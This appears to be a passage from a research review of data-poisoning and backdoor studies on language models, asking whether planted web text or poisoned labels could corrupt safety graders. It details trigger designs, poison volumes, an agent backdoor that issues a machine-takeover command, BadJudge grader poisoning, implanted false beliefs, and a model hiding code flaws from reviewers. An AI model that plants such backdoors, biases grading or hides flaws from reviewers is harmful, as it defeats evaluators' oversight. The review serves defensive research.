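Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, so their results could not show whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the corpus or a fixed number of documents. Souly and colleagues designed their experiment to distinguish between the two. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They tested each of these eight set-ups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

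The backdoor again produced gibberish, which the team measured by perplexity, a score that is higher when text is less predictable to a model. They compared each model's output with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts. A rise of 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600M model and 0.00016% for the 13B model. The backdoor was not much weaker in the larger model, as it should have been if this share determined success. The models also acquired it at similar points in training, after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents. This may be because larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the larger amount of clean text.

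Gibberish was a convenient behaviour to test because researchers can measure it during pretraining, before a model can follow instructions. But a grader that answered in gibberish would produce no valid label, and its operator would probably notice. An attacker who wanted to lower the reported harm rate would need the grader to give particular harmful responses a normal-looking "safe" label, which is a more specific behaviour to learn.

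### Clean training weakened a second backdoor

The language-switching backdoor is a closer comparison because the output remains fluent. To save computing time, Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point, using poisoned data. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. However, the model needed more of them when many appeared in the same training step, which suggests that the number of separate updates also matters.

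Once the backdoor worked almost every time, the team trained on clean text alone for at least another 1,700 steps. The success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. They tried only three mixtures and drew no general rule. In another run, they added five batches of pure poison near the end of pretraining, then finished on clean text. The success rate fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so it dropped quickly at first and then much more slowly.

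This also matters for the 250-document result. In those runs, the team spread the poison at random through the whole corpus and measured the backdoor at the end of training. Some of the poison therefore came late, with little training after it to weaken the backdoor. The attack might be less effective if all the attacker's pages came early in training.

Later training aimed at the behaviour worked much better. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. The backdoor's success rate dropped to almost zero, whether or not the model had first learned to follow instructions. This shows what training can remove when developers know which behaviour to target, which they would not know with a real model. Souly and colleagues state that they did not assess whether backdoors persist through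 realistic post-training.

### A backdoor that makes an agent act

Hu and colleagues did use a fuller post-training process and tested a more specific behaviour. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. They then turned each model into an agent, a system that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. Post-training used no poisoned data and consisted of supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program could check. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command that would let the attacker take over the user's machine.

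The team tried two kinds of trigger. One is a string that almost never occurs in normal text, so the attacker must place it in something the agent will read, such as a web page. The other is an ordinary, harmless-looking string that already occurs on the target's machines, so the victim's own request can supply it.

The table gives the backdoor success rates after all post-training, with 0.1% poison, averaged over three training runs. In the "any of 32" columns, a prompt counts as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

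| Model | Ordinary string, any of 32 | Ordinary string, one attempt | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts works makes sense for an agent, because an attacker needs to take control of the machine only once. A grader usually gives each response one verdict, so the single-attempt rate better indicates how a similar backdoor would affect a harm rate. Suppose a grader normally misses 10% of harmful responses, and a trigger flips its correct verdicts on the rest as often as these triggers worked on the 4B agent in a single attempt. The grader would then miss about 56% of triggered harmful responses at the ordinary-string rate and about 12% at the rare-string rate.

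Repeated attempts on the same prompt also tended to have the same result. If each attempt had an independent 1.8% chance of success, 32 attempts would succeed at least once on 44% of prompts, but they did so on only 10.5%. The backdoor evidently worked often on a few prompts and hardly ever on the rest. Taking the majority of several verdicts from a grader might therefore give little protection on items where a backdoor usually works.

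With the ordinary string, the 1.7B model's rate over 32 attempts ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. The 4B model's rate varied less, from 87.9% to 96.7%.

Post-training made the backdoor more visible. For the 4B model and the ordinary string, the rate over 32 attempts averaged 30.2% after pretraining and 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, then stayed close to that level. This is probably because a freshly pretrained model has not yet learned the chat format the team used for testing. A company that screened a base model this way before turning it into a grader could miss a backdoor that appears only after fine-tuning.

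The gap between the two triggers is harder to interpret because the tests differed in more than the trigger. The ordinary string was part of a request to set up software, where downloading and running something is a natural response, while the rare string was in a block of text attached to an unrelated task.

The controls were also less complete for the ordinary string. Clean models never produced the command on any prompt, so the poison was certainly the cause. When the trigger was removed from the rare-string tasks, poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples. The team does not report testing the setup requests without the ordinary string, so some of the 92.7% could be a response to the type of request rather than to the string.

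The ordinary string did work in forms the model had never seen. After supervised fine-tuning, the 4B model's success rate was 92.0% on new examples of the string and 92.2% on examples from the poisoned data, so it had learned a general pattern rather than memorized those examples. A phrase typical of one developer's outputs could work the same way on a grader without looking suspicious to testers.

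### Why stated rules outlasted sample dialogues

All the figures in the table come from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if describing how a system behaves. The team also tried sample dialogues in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant responded with the command, but these had little effect after post-training. For the 4B model, the rate over 32 attempts was 3.2% with the ordinary string and 0.0% with the rare one.

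Hu and colleagues suggest that a dialogue teaches the model a way of responding, which clean post-training tends to overwrite because it consists largely of dialogues that teach other ways of responding in similar situations. The model treats a stated rule as a fact, they argue, and can still draw on it when choosing what to do, because post-training teaches the model how to use its tools but not that the fact is false. The rule also isn't tied to a chat format, so the attacker doesn't have to guess one.

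The explanation is plausible, but the team didn't test it directly, and the two sets of documents differed in other ways. The prose came in 50 styles, such as forum answers and manuals, while the dialogues came in 20. A more varied set may generalise better. Backdoors planted through dialogues can also last, as the gibberish backdoor of Zhang and colleagues did.

Developers therefore can't rely on a filter that looks for chat transcripts in web data, because it would catch the weaker kind of poison and miss the stronger kind.

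### A fixed number or a fixed share?

For a large model, measuring poison as a share of the corpus gives a very different amount from counting documents. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 10 billion tokens, while the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment contained 420,000. An attacker with a few websites might be able to plant 420,000 tokens but not 10 billion.

The studies of triggers that produce gibberish agree more than their headline findings suggest. Zhang and colleagues found that one million poisoned tokens were clearly enough and 100,000 were not. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough and 100 documents, or about 168,000 tokens, were not. Both results are consistent with a threshold of a few hundred thousand tokens. Zhang's team described it as a share of the training data because all its models had the same amount of data, while Souly's team described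 it as a number of documents because it varied that amount.

The agent backdoor needed much more. The 0.1% in the main experiment was 100 million tokens, in about 500,000 short documents. Hu and colleagues also ran smaller tests, with one training run each. These are the rare-string results after all post-training:

| Poisoned documents | Model | Corpus (tokens) | Share of tokens | Success in any of 32 attempts |
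|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.6B | 15 billion | 0.0003% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 1.7B | 40 billion | 0.0001% | 0.0% |
| 2,500 | 0.6B | 15 billion | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 2,500 | 4B | 100 billion | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6B | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 50,000 | 1.7B | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 50,000 | 4B | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| About 500,000 | 4B | 100 billion | 0.1% | 20.0% |

With the ordinary string, 250 documents also produced nothing at any of the three sizes. This is consistent with the earlier finding that 250 were enough, because these documents averaged about 200 tokens, against 1,680 in the gibberish experiment. But length doesn't fully explain the difference, because the 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens in total, slightly more than the 250 longer ones, and the 4B model still produced the command in only 0.07% of single attempts.

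Neither the number of documents nor their share of the corpus predicts the results in this table, and single runs vary too much to support a rule. The same 50,000 documents gave 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% at the three model sizes. The 1.7B model's 20.8% is higher than the 9.4% from the best of its three main runs, which used ten times as many documents and a larger corpus.

Three differences could explain why the agent backdoor was so much harder to plant. The agent had to produce a particular command, while the gibberish models only had to stop making sense. The agent test required that command to appear in the output, while the gibberish test measured perplexity, which can rise with any breakdown. The agent also went through three stages of post-training before the test, and the gibberish models went through none. Nobody has varied these differences one at a time. The "constant number" finding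 therefore shows that the surrounding clean text matters little for simple backdoors, but not that 250 documents would be enough for every behaviour. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

The effect of model size is also unsettled. Larger models were more vulnerable in the main agent experiment, where the amount of data stayed the same, but size made little difference in the gibberish experiment, where data grew with model size. The two results are consistent if larger models learn more from each poisoned document but also see more clean text. But Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of a planted preference after fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, which is a guess because their biggest model had 4 billion parameters.

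### Backdoors whose trigger never appears in the data

Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed in *Winter Soldier* that searching the corpus for a suspected trigger can fail. They wanted to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained a model on their data. Using their own model, they computed texts that contained neither a secret prompt nor its response, but would push another model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on that pair would.

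The researchers pretrained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters on data in which less than 0.005% of the tokens were poison. Given the secret prompt, the models ranked parts of the secret response among their 20 most likely next tokens far more often than expected by chance. For the largest model, the probability of such a result by chance was about 1 in 10⁵⁵. The poisoned models' benchmark scores did not differ significantly from those of clean models. The test is lenient, though, because a token can be among the 20 most likely without the model ever writing it.

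To compute the texts, an attacker must know the target's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and first train a similar model. The resulting texts are mostly nonsense, and a standard quality classifier rejected all of them. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test whether the effect survives post-training. For now, ordinary quality filtering appears to be a better defence against this attack than searching for triggers.

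### Would fine-tuning a guard model remove the backdoor?

A guard model is fine-tuned mainly on verdicts, the behaviour an attacker would want to corrupt, and the experiments give some reason to expect this to weaken a backdoor. When the poison consisted of examples and later training covered the same kind of behaviour, the backdoor usually faded. Safety training left no measurable jailbreak, training on English answers to German questions removed the language switch, and clean training on commands removed most of the agent backdoor planted through dialogues. But the gibberish backdoor survived training on thousands of coherent sample responses.

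Stated rules are the more worrying case. Although about half of the main fine-tuning examples for the agents in Hu and colleagues concerned command-line work, the backdoor survived in the 4B model. A web page that describes some kind of content as harmless is closer to a stated rule than to a graded example, so a guard model's training might not correct what the base model learned from it. But Qwen3Guard's 1.19 million labelled records are about nine times the agents' 135,274 main fine-tuning examples, and each one trains the model to give a verdict. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

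A prompted general-purpose grader skips this step, so any backdoor that survived its ordinary post-training would still be there when it began grading.

Researchers could settle much of this by pretraining one model with poison and one without, fine-tuning both as guard models on the same clean records, and comparing how often each misses harmful responses with and without the trigger. This would take a moderate amount of computing at the sizes studied so far. Hu and colleagues pretrained each 4B model in about four and a half days on 16 processors, and supervised fine-tuning took less than eight hours.

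## Can planted text change a model's preferences, and would a grader's verdicts follow?

Planted text can change a model's preferences without any trigger. Experiments differ in how much of the change lasts through post-training, and no published experiment appears to have tested whether it affects a grader's safety verdicts. An attacker who plants a general bias doesn't need to get a trigger into the graded response, but the bias is easier to detect than a backdoor.

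### One hundred planted preferences

Besides their three backdoors, Zhang and colleagues tested poison without a trigger. They chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Mont Blanc or Mount Everest is higher. In the poisoned dialogues, a user asks for a comparison and the assistant always favours the same side. The team chose that side at random for products and always chose the wrong answer for facts. The poison again made up 0.1% of the training tokens.

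To measure a preference, the team compared the probabilities that a model gave to two sentences with the names swapped. The attack succeeded on a question if

p("A is better than B") > p("B is better than A")

where A is the planted favourite. The test questions did not appear in the poison.

Even after supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the poisoned models favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. The effect had no clear relation to model size between 604 million and 7 billion parameters. It could also appear in free text, as in one published sample where a fully post-trained 7B model claimed that California is larger than Texas and gave false figures to support this.

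### A shift of 19 points, then 2.6

Graf and colleagues ran a similar test with text written to resemble web comments. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with poison that favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety examples. The table compares each poisoned model with a clean model of the same size. It shows how many percentage points more often the poisoned model preferred the planted favourite, averaged over the three pairs.

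| Model | Pretrained, 0.001% poison | Pretrained, 0.01% | Pretrained, 0.1% | Fine-tuned, 0.001% | Fine-tuned, 0.01% | Fine-tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150M | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260M | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709M | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3B | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

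With 0.1% of its training data poisoned, the pretrained 1.3B model preferred the option the planted text favoured 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the clean model. After fine-tuning, this gap fell from 19 points to 2.6, while the 65M model's gap fell from 18.6 points to 7.4.

The small effects that remained at the two largest model sizes are hard to interpret. Each figure comes from only 20 test questions for each of three pairs, and more poison did not leave a larger effect. At 709M, the remaining effect fell from 1.5 points to 0.9 when the amount of poison rose a hundredfold. All six figures are positive, which suggests that some effect remained. But when the team removed the question-and-answer labels from the poison, which would make it harder to filter, the 1.3B model showed no remaining effect (−0.3 points).

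In the pretrained models, the amount of poisoned text predicts the shifts much better than its share of the corpus does, so an attacker may need a fixed amount of text rather than a fixed share. This agrees with what Souly and colleagues found for gibberish. Graf's team trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the larger models' training data included more poison at the same percentage. The 65M model at 0.01% and the 709M model at 0.001% both trained on between 260,000 and 284,000 poisoned tokens, and they shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points. With ten times as much poison, they shifted by 18.6 and 17.6 points.

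At about 50 tokens per comment, 284,000 tokens is roughly 5,700 comments in the finished corpus. At the survival rates from the Dolma 3 simulation, an attacker would have to post about 140,000 comments for that many to end up in the corpus.

Models that had seen equal amounts of poison diverged after fine-tuning. In one comparison, the 65M model kept 5.5 points of the preference and the 709M model kept 1.5. In another, they kept 7.4 and 2.7. The amount of poison therefore does not explain why the larger models lost more of the preference.

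### Why did size have opposite effects?

The agent backdoor, by contrast, was stronger in larger models. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. If that held for every rare association, Graf's larger models should have kept more of the planted preference, but they kept less.

One possible reason is that clean fine-tuning data never contain the trigger, so they don't correct the response to it. This can't be the whole explanation, because general chat data probably contain few comparisons of Boeing with Airbus either.

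The form of the poison may matter more. Each of Graf's experiments used only 40 short texts. Filling 0.1% of the 1.3B model's corpus meant repeating each text about 26,000 times, compared with 1,300 times for the 65M model. A model that sees the same words so often may memorise them in their original format instead of learning a general preference. The test would then exaggerate the loss, because the team questioned each pretrained model in the format of its own poison but the fine-tuned models in a chat format. The documents behind Hu's backdoor were much more varied, which gave the models more to generalise from.

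Zhang's results fit this explanation. Their poisoned data also had 40 questions per pair, but it covered 100 pairs and five chat formats, so each dialogue appeared only about 500 times. The preference lasted through post-training in models larger than any of Graf's, even though the final chat format differed from all five.

The two tests also required different abilities. The backdoor counts only if the agent writes a working command, which a small model may fail to do even if it has learned the association. The other test compares the probabilities of two given sentences, which doesn't require that skill. Some of the growth in Hu's results could therefore reflect competence at the task.

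The repetition explanation accounts for the most results, but nobody has tested it. A direct test would keep the model and the number of poisoned tokens fixed, vary how many different texts contain the claim, and question the model in both formats before and after fine-tuning. Until someone does this, Graf's downward trend is weak evidence that a large commercial grader would be safe from planted preferences.

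### How far an implanted belief carries

Researchers have implanted false beliefs much more firmly by training finished models on a large, varied set of documents. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) did this for safety purposes, such as replacing a model's dangerous knowledge with harmless errors. They count a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in many contexts. In the main experiments, they trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on 40,000 generated documents that treated a false claim as true. The model came to accept all but the most implausible claims. Three Claude models of increasing capability accepted the least plausible claims to roughly the same degree, so greater capability did not protect a model.

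In one experiment, the team taught a model false instructions for four dangerous tasks. When they bypassed its refusals with a jailbreak, it almost always gave the false version. Its overall capability scores hardly changed, and false training on the two chemical topics did not lower its score on college chemistry questions. A similar error could affect a grader that has to judge whether a response gives real help with a weapon, because it needs to know what would work. If it had learned a false method, it might mark a correct one as useless and therefore harmless, while still passing a chemistry test.

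In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how far such beliefs carry over to new tasks. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F applied this belief when it wrote software for an oven. The belief also affected its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, because hotter ovens wear out sooner.

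The implanted beliefs usually survived four rounds of argument with another model. In Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, more reasoning did not consistently weaken them. In the test closest to grading, the model had to find the error in a passage that relied on the implanted claim. It usually failed, except when the claim was very implausible. For example, a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but rejected it when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

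A belief can also affect a model's behaviour after the model has rejected it. Wang and colleagues instructed a model to hide flaws in code and implanted the claim that human reviewers skip any code marked with a certain kind of comment. The model almost always recognised this claim as false when it saw it beside the truth, yet it still sometimes added such comments to its code. Asking a grader whether a planted claim is true may therefore not show whether the claim influences its verdicts.

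These methods gave the researchers far more control than a web attacker would have. They trained models that had already learned to follow instructions, and did no later training that could weaken the belief. Half of the documents in Slocum's training set supported the false claim. A web attacker's text might be 0.1% of a corpus or less, and the model would still go through the rest of pretraining and all of post-training after seeing it. The results are best read as an upper limit on what planted web text could do to a model of the same kind.

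### From facts to values

Slocum and colleagues implanted isolated facts and did not test beliefs about what is right or acceptable. A safety verdict involves both, because a grader may have to decide whether a mixture is explosive and whether a response should describe it.

Some evidence suggests that documents can also change values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a written specification of how the model should behave, then gave them ordinary alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents discussed. If guard models work the same way, a clean set of labelled examples would not fully determine how they treat cases outside that set. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a preliminary experiment,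 Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents that only discussed exploiting flaws in a task's scoring could make a model exploit such flaws more or less often.

Other results suggest limits to what planted text can change. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, that described reward hacking as helpful for alignment. This belief was meant to stop the model from developing wider bad behaviour when later training rewarded hacking, but it did not. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, models trained on liberal or conservative conversations shifted less on questions further from politics, although the training still affected results on a separate test of gender bias. A belief about one kind of content may therefore spread to similar cases without changing a grader's general standard of harm.

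### From a preference to a verdict

The most direct evidence that pretraining affects grading comes from reward models, which score responses so that another model can learn to produce better ones. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models trained from different base models with the same data and settings, and finds lasting differences in the values they favour. Fine-tuning a model for grading therefore doesn't necessarily remove what it learned in pretraining. But the base models came from different developers and differed in their entire training, so the experiment can't show whether a few thousand planted comments would have a measurable effect.

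Zhang and Graf's test resembles pairwise grading in that a model chooses between two options, but their models saw only two company names. A grader reads two responses, and the differences between them may easily outweigh a mild preference for one company. A planted preference would have the most influence when the responses are about equally good.

Most safety grading is pointwise, so claims like "A's products are safe" or "this kind of request is harmless" would be more relevant for an attacker to plant than "A is better than B." A grader can't use that comparison to judge whether a single response from A is harmful.

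Even then, a small bias would change only borderline verdicts. Suppose a grader gives a response a probability p of being harmful, and a program marks it harmful if p exceeds 0.5. In terms of log-odds, the condition is

z = log(p / (1 − p)) > 0

If a planted belief lowers z by b for responses on some subject, the verdict changes only for those where z was between 0 and b. If b is 0.5, a value made up for illustration, those are the responses that would otherwise have scored between 0.50 and 0.62. A response that would have scored 0.90 drops to about 0.85 and still counts as harmful.

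In the earlier example, developers A and B had models with true harm rates of 25% and 20%, and a sound grader missed 10% of harmful responses from each. For A's model to appear safer, a biased grader would have to miss about 28% of A's harmful responses, so the bias would have to change the verdict on roughly another 18% of them. Those responses would have to be close to the grader's threshold, which is more likely for a disputed subject, such as chemistry with both medical and military uses, than for openly violent requests. Implanted beliefs also seem most durable on disputed subjects, where a false claim is not obviously absurd.

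The rubric might limit the effect, depending on what it contains. Slocum and colleagues told their models that they had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, but this weakened the beliefs only slightly. A general instruction to be impartial may help a grader just as little. A rubric that lists particular content as harmful should help more, because the grader can apply a rule instead of relying on what it believes about the subject. Fine-tuning may have a similar effect on a guard model if the labelled examples cover the same subject. If they don't, the model has to generalize from other examples, and a planted belief could influence how it does so.

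### Developer names and blind grading

An attacker who wants to favour one developer needs something in the graded text that identifies that developer. Putting a rare trigger there requires control over the candidate model's training, its instructions or the test prompts, which an outsider usually lacks.

A developer's name can appear in the text a grader reads without an attacker putting it there. It appears in a model's output when a user asks who made the model, and some models' refusals refer to their developer's policies. An evaluator may also show the grader a model's system prompt, which often names the developer. A planted preference for that developer, or a backdoor triggered by its name, could then affect some verdicts without the attacker doing anything at grading time.

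Evaluators could remove some of these cues by replacing company and model names with neutral labels before grading. This is easy to do without knowing what the poison is, but it leaves other signs of a response's origin, such as its layout, its usual phrases and the way it refuses. It also would not correct a false belief about the subject of the response, since the grader has to know what the response is about.

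An evaluator could also test for this by having the grader judge the same responses with the real name, a competitor's name and no name, then measuring how often the verdict changes. Only the name differs, so a consistent shift in one direction would show that the name influences the grader. The test could not show that an attacker was responsible, because ordinary web text also contains opinions about AI companies. Either cause would have the same effect on the published harm rate and the same remedy.

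### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published an experiment that poisons a pretraining corpus and then measures a grader's safety verdicts. Zhang's and Graf's teams measured preferences, and Wang's and Slocum's teams implanted beliefs after post-training. Each experiment covers only part of how web text could change a verdict, and the experiments used different models and different amounts of poison.

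To test poison that has no trigger, researchers could extend the comparison of clean and poisoned base models proposed earlier for backdoors. The poisoned version would train on documents claiming that a certain kind of harmful content is safe. A third version would train on the same number of documents about the same subject, but without the false claims, to show whether extra exposure to the subject alone changes the verdicts. Researchers would turn each version into both a prompted grader and a guard model, then have all the graders judge the same human-labelled responses on the target subject and on unrelated ones.

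The main result would be the missed-harm rate on the target subject, compared across the three versions. For the standard 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15%, the researchers would need about 700 truly harmful responses. They could reuse these for every grader, so people would label them only once. They would also need several training runs per version, because the agent backdoor varied so much between runs. Measuring the planted belief after each stage of training would show whether it disappeared before the model became a grader or remained without affecting verdicts.

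Graf's team pretrained each 1.3B model in about nine hours on four computing nodes. But a model that small may grade poorly, and its results might not apply to the much larger models that evaluators use.

As a cheaper first experiment, researchers could use synthetic documents to implant a belief about harmful content in an existing open model, then fine-tune it as a guard model on clean labels. These conditions favor the attack, so if the verdicts didn't change, a weaker attack through web comments would be unlikely to succeed. If they did change, the researchers could reduce the number of documents until the effect disappeared, then compare that number with how many an attacker could plausibly get past data curation.

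## What happens when a grader's fine-tuning data are poisoned?

Researchers have poisoned graders' fine-tuning data and measured how the verdicts changed, but nobody appears to have done the same with pretraining data. An attacker who can set the labels on a small share of the records can usually get the verdict they want whenever a trigger appears. Attackers have much less control over the verdicts if they can only contribute text that others label. Most of this evidence comes from one study. Al Masoud and colleagues reviewed 45 papers on the security of graders and listed only one that poisoned a grader's training data.

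### What a training record contains

That study is *BadJudge*. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BadJudge*, describe a training record for pointwise grading as

(i, r, a, e) → (v, s)

In a fine-tuning record that scores a single response, the input is the instruction given to the candidate model, the model's response, a reference answer and the rubric. The output is written feedback and a score, which the grader learns to produce from the input. A pairwise record has two responses, feedback on both, and the choice between them. Records for a guard model are simpler, usually a prompt or response with a label.

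In one public preference dataset that Tong's team discuss, a crowd worker writes the instruction, receives responses from two models and rates them, so a single dishonest worker would control both the instruction and the label. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of poisoned preference data in image generation, reports that developers in that field also crowdsource such data at scale.

Language models write much of the training data for guard models, and a guard can learn a bad rule from this data even without an attacker. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examines public training sets that developers built using safety-trained models. In two of them, WildGuardMix and GR-Train, refusals of harmful prompts were almost always labeled "harmless". A guard can then learn that the wording of a refusal means "harmless", whatever else the response contains. In tests on nine guard models from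 six families, such wording could change a verdict from harmful to harmless even though the harmful content remained. A backdoor works the same way, except that an attacker creates the association between a feature of the text and the label.

### Three levels of access

Tong's team fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to score responses from 1 to 5. They used 100,000 records from Feedback-Collection, a public set of graded responses, and poisoned 10% of them in the main runs. The grader then scored the general quality, not the safety, of a candidate model's responses to 80 prompts from MT-Bench, a standard set of open-ended questions.

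The team also trained the candidate model to include the trigger in every response. The imagined attacker is therefore a developer who owns the candidate model and has some influence over the grader's data.

The experiment compared three levels of access to the training data:

| Access | Example in *BadJudge* | Attacker chooses the text | Attacker chooses the labels | Attacker chooses which records to poison |
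|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | "Web poisoning" | Yes | No | No |
| Partial | Malicious annotator | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full | Poisoned weights offered for download | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At each level, the team tried three triggers: a rare word, a writing style and a sentence structure. The rare word is the easiest for a model to learn and for a person to notice. The table shows the results when the attacker wanted a high score. "Top scores" is the share of the 80 responses that received a 5.

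| Access | Trigger | Mean score, clean grader | Mean score, poisoned grader | Top scores, clean grader | Top scores, poisoned grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Rare word | 1.31 | 2.33 | 0% | 1.25% |
| Minimal | Style | 1.55 | 1.24 | 0% | 0% |
| Minimal | Structure | 1.39 | 1.34 | 0% | 0% |
| Partial | Rare word | 1.35 | 2.96 | 0% | 25.0% |
| Partial | Style | 2.38 | 4.62 | 13.8% | 85.0% |
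| Partial | Structure | 1.38 | 1.70 | 0% | 10.0% |
| Full | Rare word | 1.51 | 4.90 | 0% | 93.8% |
| Full | Style | 1.77 | 4.00 | 5.0% | 62.5% |
| Full | Structure | 1.77 | 4.71 | 5.0% | 87.5% |

With full access, the rare word led the poisoned grader to give poor responses nearly perfect scores. It gave 75 of the 80 responses a 5, while GPT-4o-mini, the team's second grader, gave them an average of 1.61.

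With minimal access, the rare word raised the mean score by about a point, but only one response in 80 got the top score. The two subtler triggers didn't raise scores. The paper's abstract describes the one-point rise as "20% score inflation", apparently because one point is a fifth of the top score of 5. A rise of this size could change a ranking of models with similar scores, but if a program passed only responses that scored 5, the attack would have changed only one verdict.

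More access did not always make the attack stronger, as the style trigger worked better with partial access than with full access. Some of this difference may be noise. The attacker's access should not affect an unpoisoned grader, yet the clean grader's mean for the style trigger ranged from 1.55 to 2.38 across the three comparisons. The clean means for the rare word were much closer together, so the one-point rise with minimal access is probably real.

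The paper reports its main results as averages over three random seeds, but every percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number of responses out of 80. Averages over three runs would rarely all do that, so the table may show single runs. Single runs may be unrepresentative, because the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in an agent varied greatly between runs that differed only in their random seed.

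The team also tested an attack on a competitor, in which the trigger was meant to produce the lowest score. The clean grader already gave the lowest score to between 61% and 81% of these responses, which left little room for the attack. When the attacker controlled the labels, the poisoned grader gave the lowest score to at least 95%. When the attacker had minimal access, the two subtler triggers raised the share by 20 and 22.5 percentage points, but the rare word lowered it by 23.8 points. In a safety evaluation, an attack like this would make a rival's model look more harmful than it is.

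### "Web poisoning" without the web

The minimal level's name is misleading because Tong and colleagues directly edited the text of fine-tuning records. They argue that an attacker could post text on websites for a crawler to collect for a grader's base model, but they didn't poison a pretraining corpus, and their text didn't have to get through curation or survive later training. Each edited record also came with a score for the grader to learn, which an ordinary web page doesn't have.

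The experiment better represents someone who contributes responses to a public grading dataset but can't influence the people who label them. The team edited only records that already had the top score, assuming that an attacker can write good responses and expect good grades for them. An attacker on the open web would have less control, so the single top score is no evidence that planted web pages can corrupt a grader.

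Honest labels weaken the attack because the grader can predict the scores without using the trigger. If a good response contains the trigger and gets a 5, its quality already explains the score, so the grader is likely to learn little about the trigger. Only the trigger explains a 5 for a bad response that contains it. An organisation that collects text from strangers but labels it independently therefore has some protection.

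The experiment may exaggerate this protection, because the weaker attacker also seems to have poisoned fewer records. Feedback-Collection has equal numbers of records with each score. If the team drew a random 10% of the records and edited only those with the top score, about 2,000 records contained the trigger, compared with 10,000 at the other access levels. A fair test of access would use the same number of poisoned records at every level.

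### The 1% result assumes full access

The paper's best-known claim is that poisoning 1% of the training data (1,000 records) triples the attacker's score. The attacker in that test used the rare word and had full access, so the claim does not apply to a malicious annotator or to someone posting on the web.

The paper also gives conflicting figures for this result. The main text reports that the mean score rises from 1.4 to 4.6, with top scores 81.2% of the time, but the introduction gives 76.4% for top scores. A table in the appendix shows the mean rising from 2.03 to 4.54, with top scores 76.3% of the time. All of these figures describe a strong attack, but whether the mean score triples or only slightly more than doubles depends on which baseline is right.

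The figures are more seriously inconsistent on whether anyone would notice the poisoning. To check that a poisoned grader still behaved normally, the team measured how often it gave the same score as GPT-4o-mini to responses without the trigger. This agreement drops by about five points at 1% poison in the main text, but falls from 45.0% to 22.5% in the appendix, a change that a routine test could easily detect.

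Even the clean grader was not very accurate by this measure. In the main experiment, it agreed with GPT-4o-mini on only 34 of 80 responses (42.5%), and the small sample gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. After poisoning, agreement ranged from 20.0% to 55.0%, and in several cases it was higher than before. The results therefore show that the attacker could control triggered scores, but they are weak evidence that the grader otherwise worked normally. A much more accurate grader might also respond differently to the same poison.

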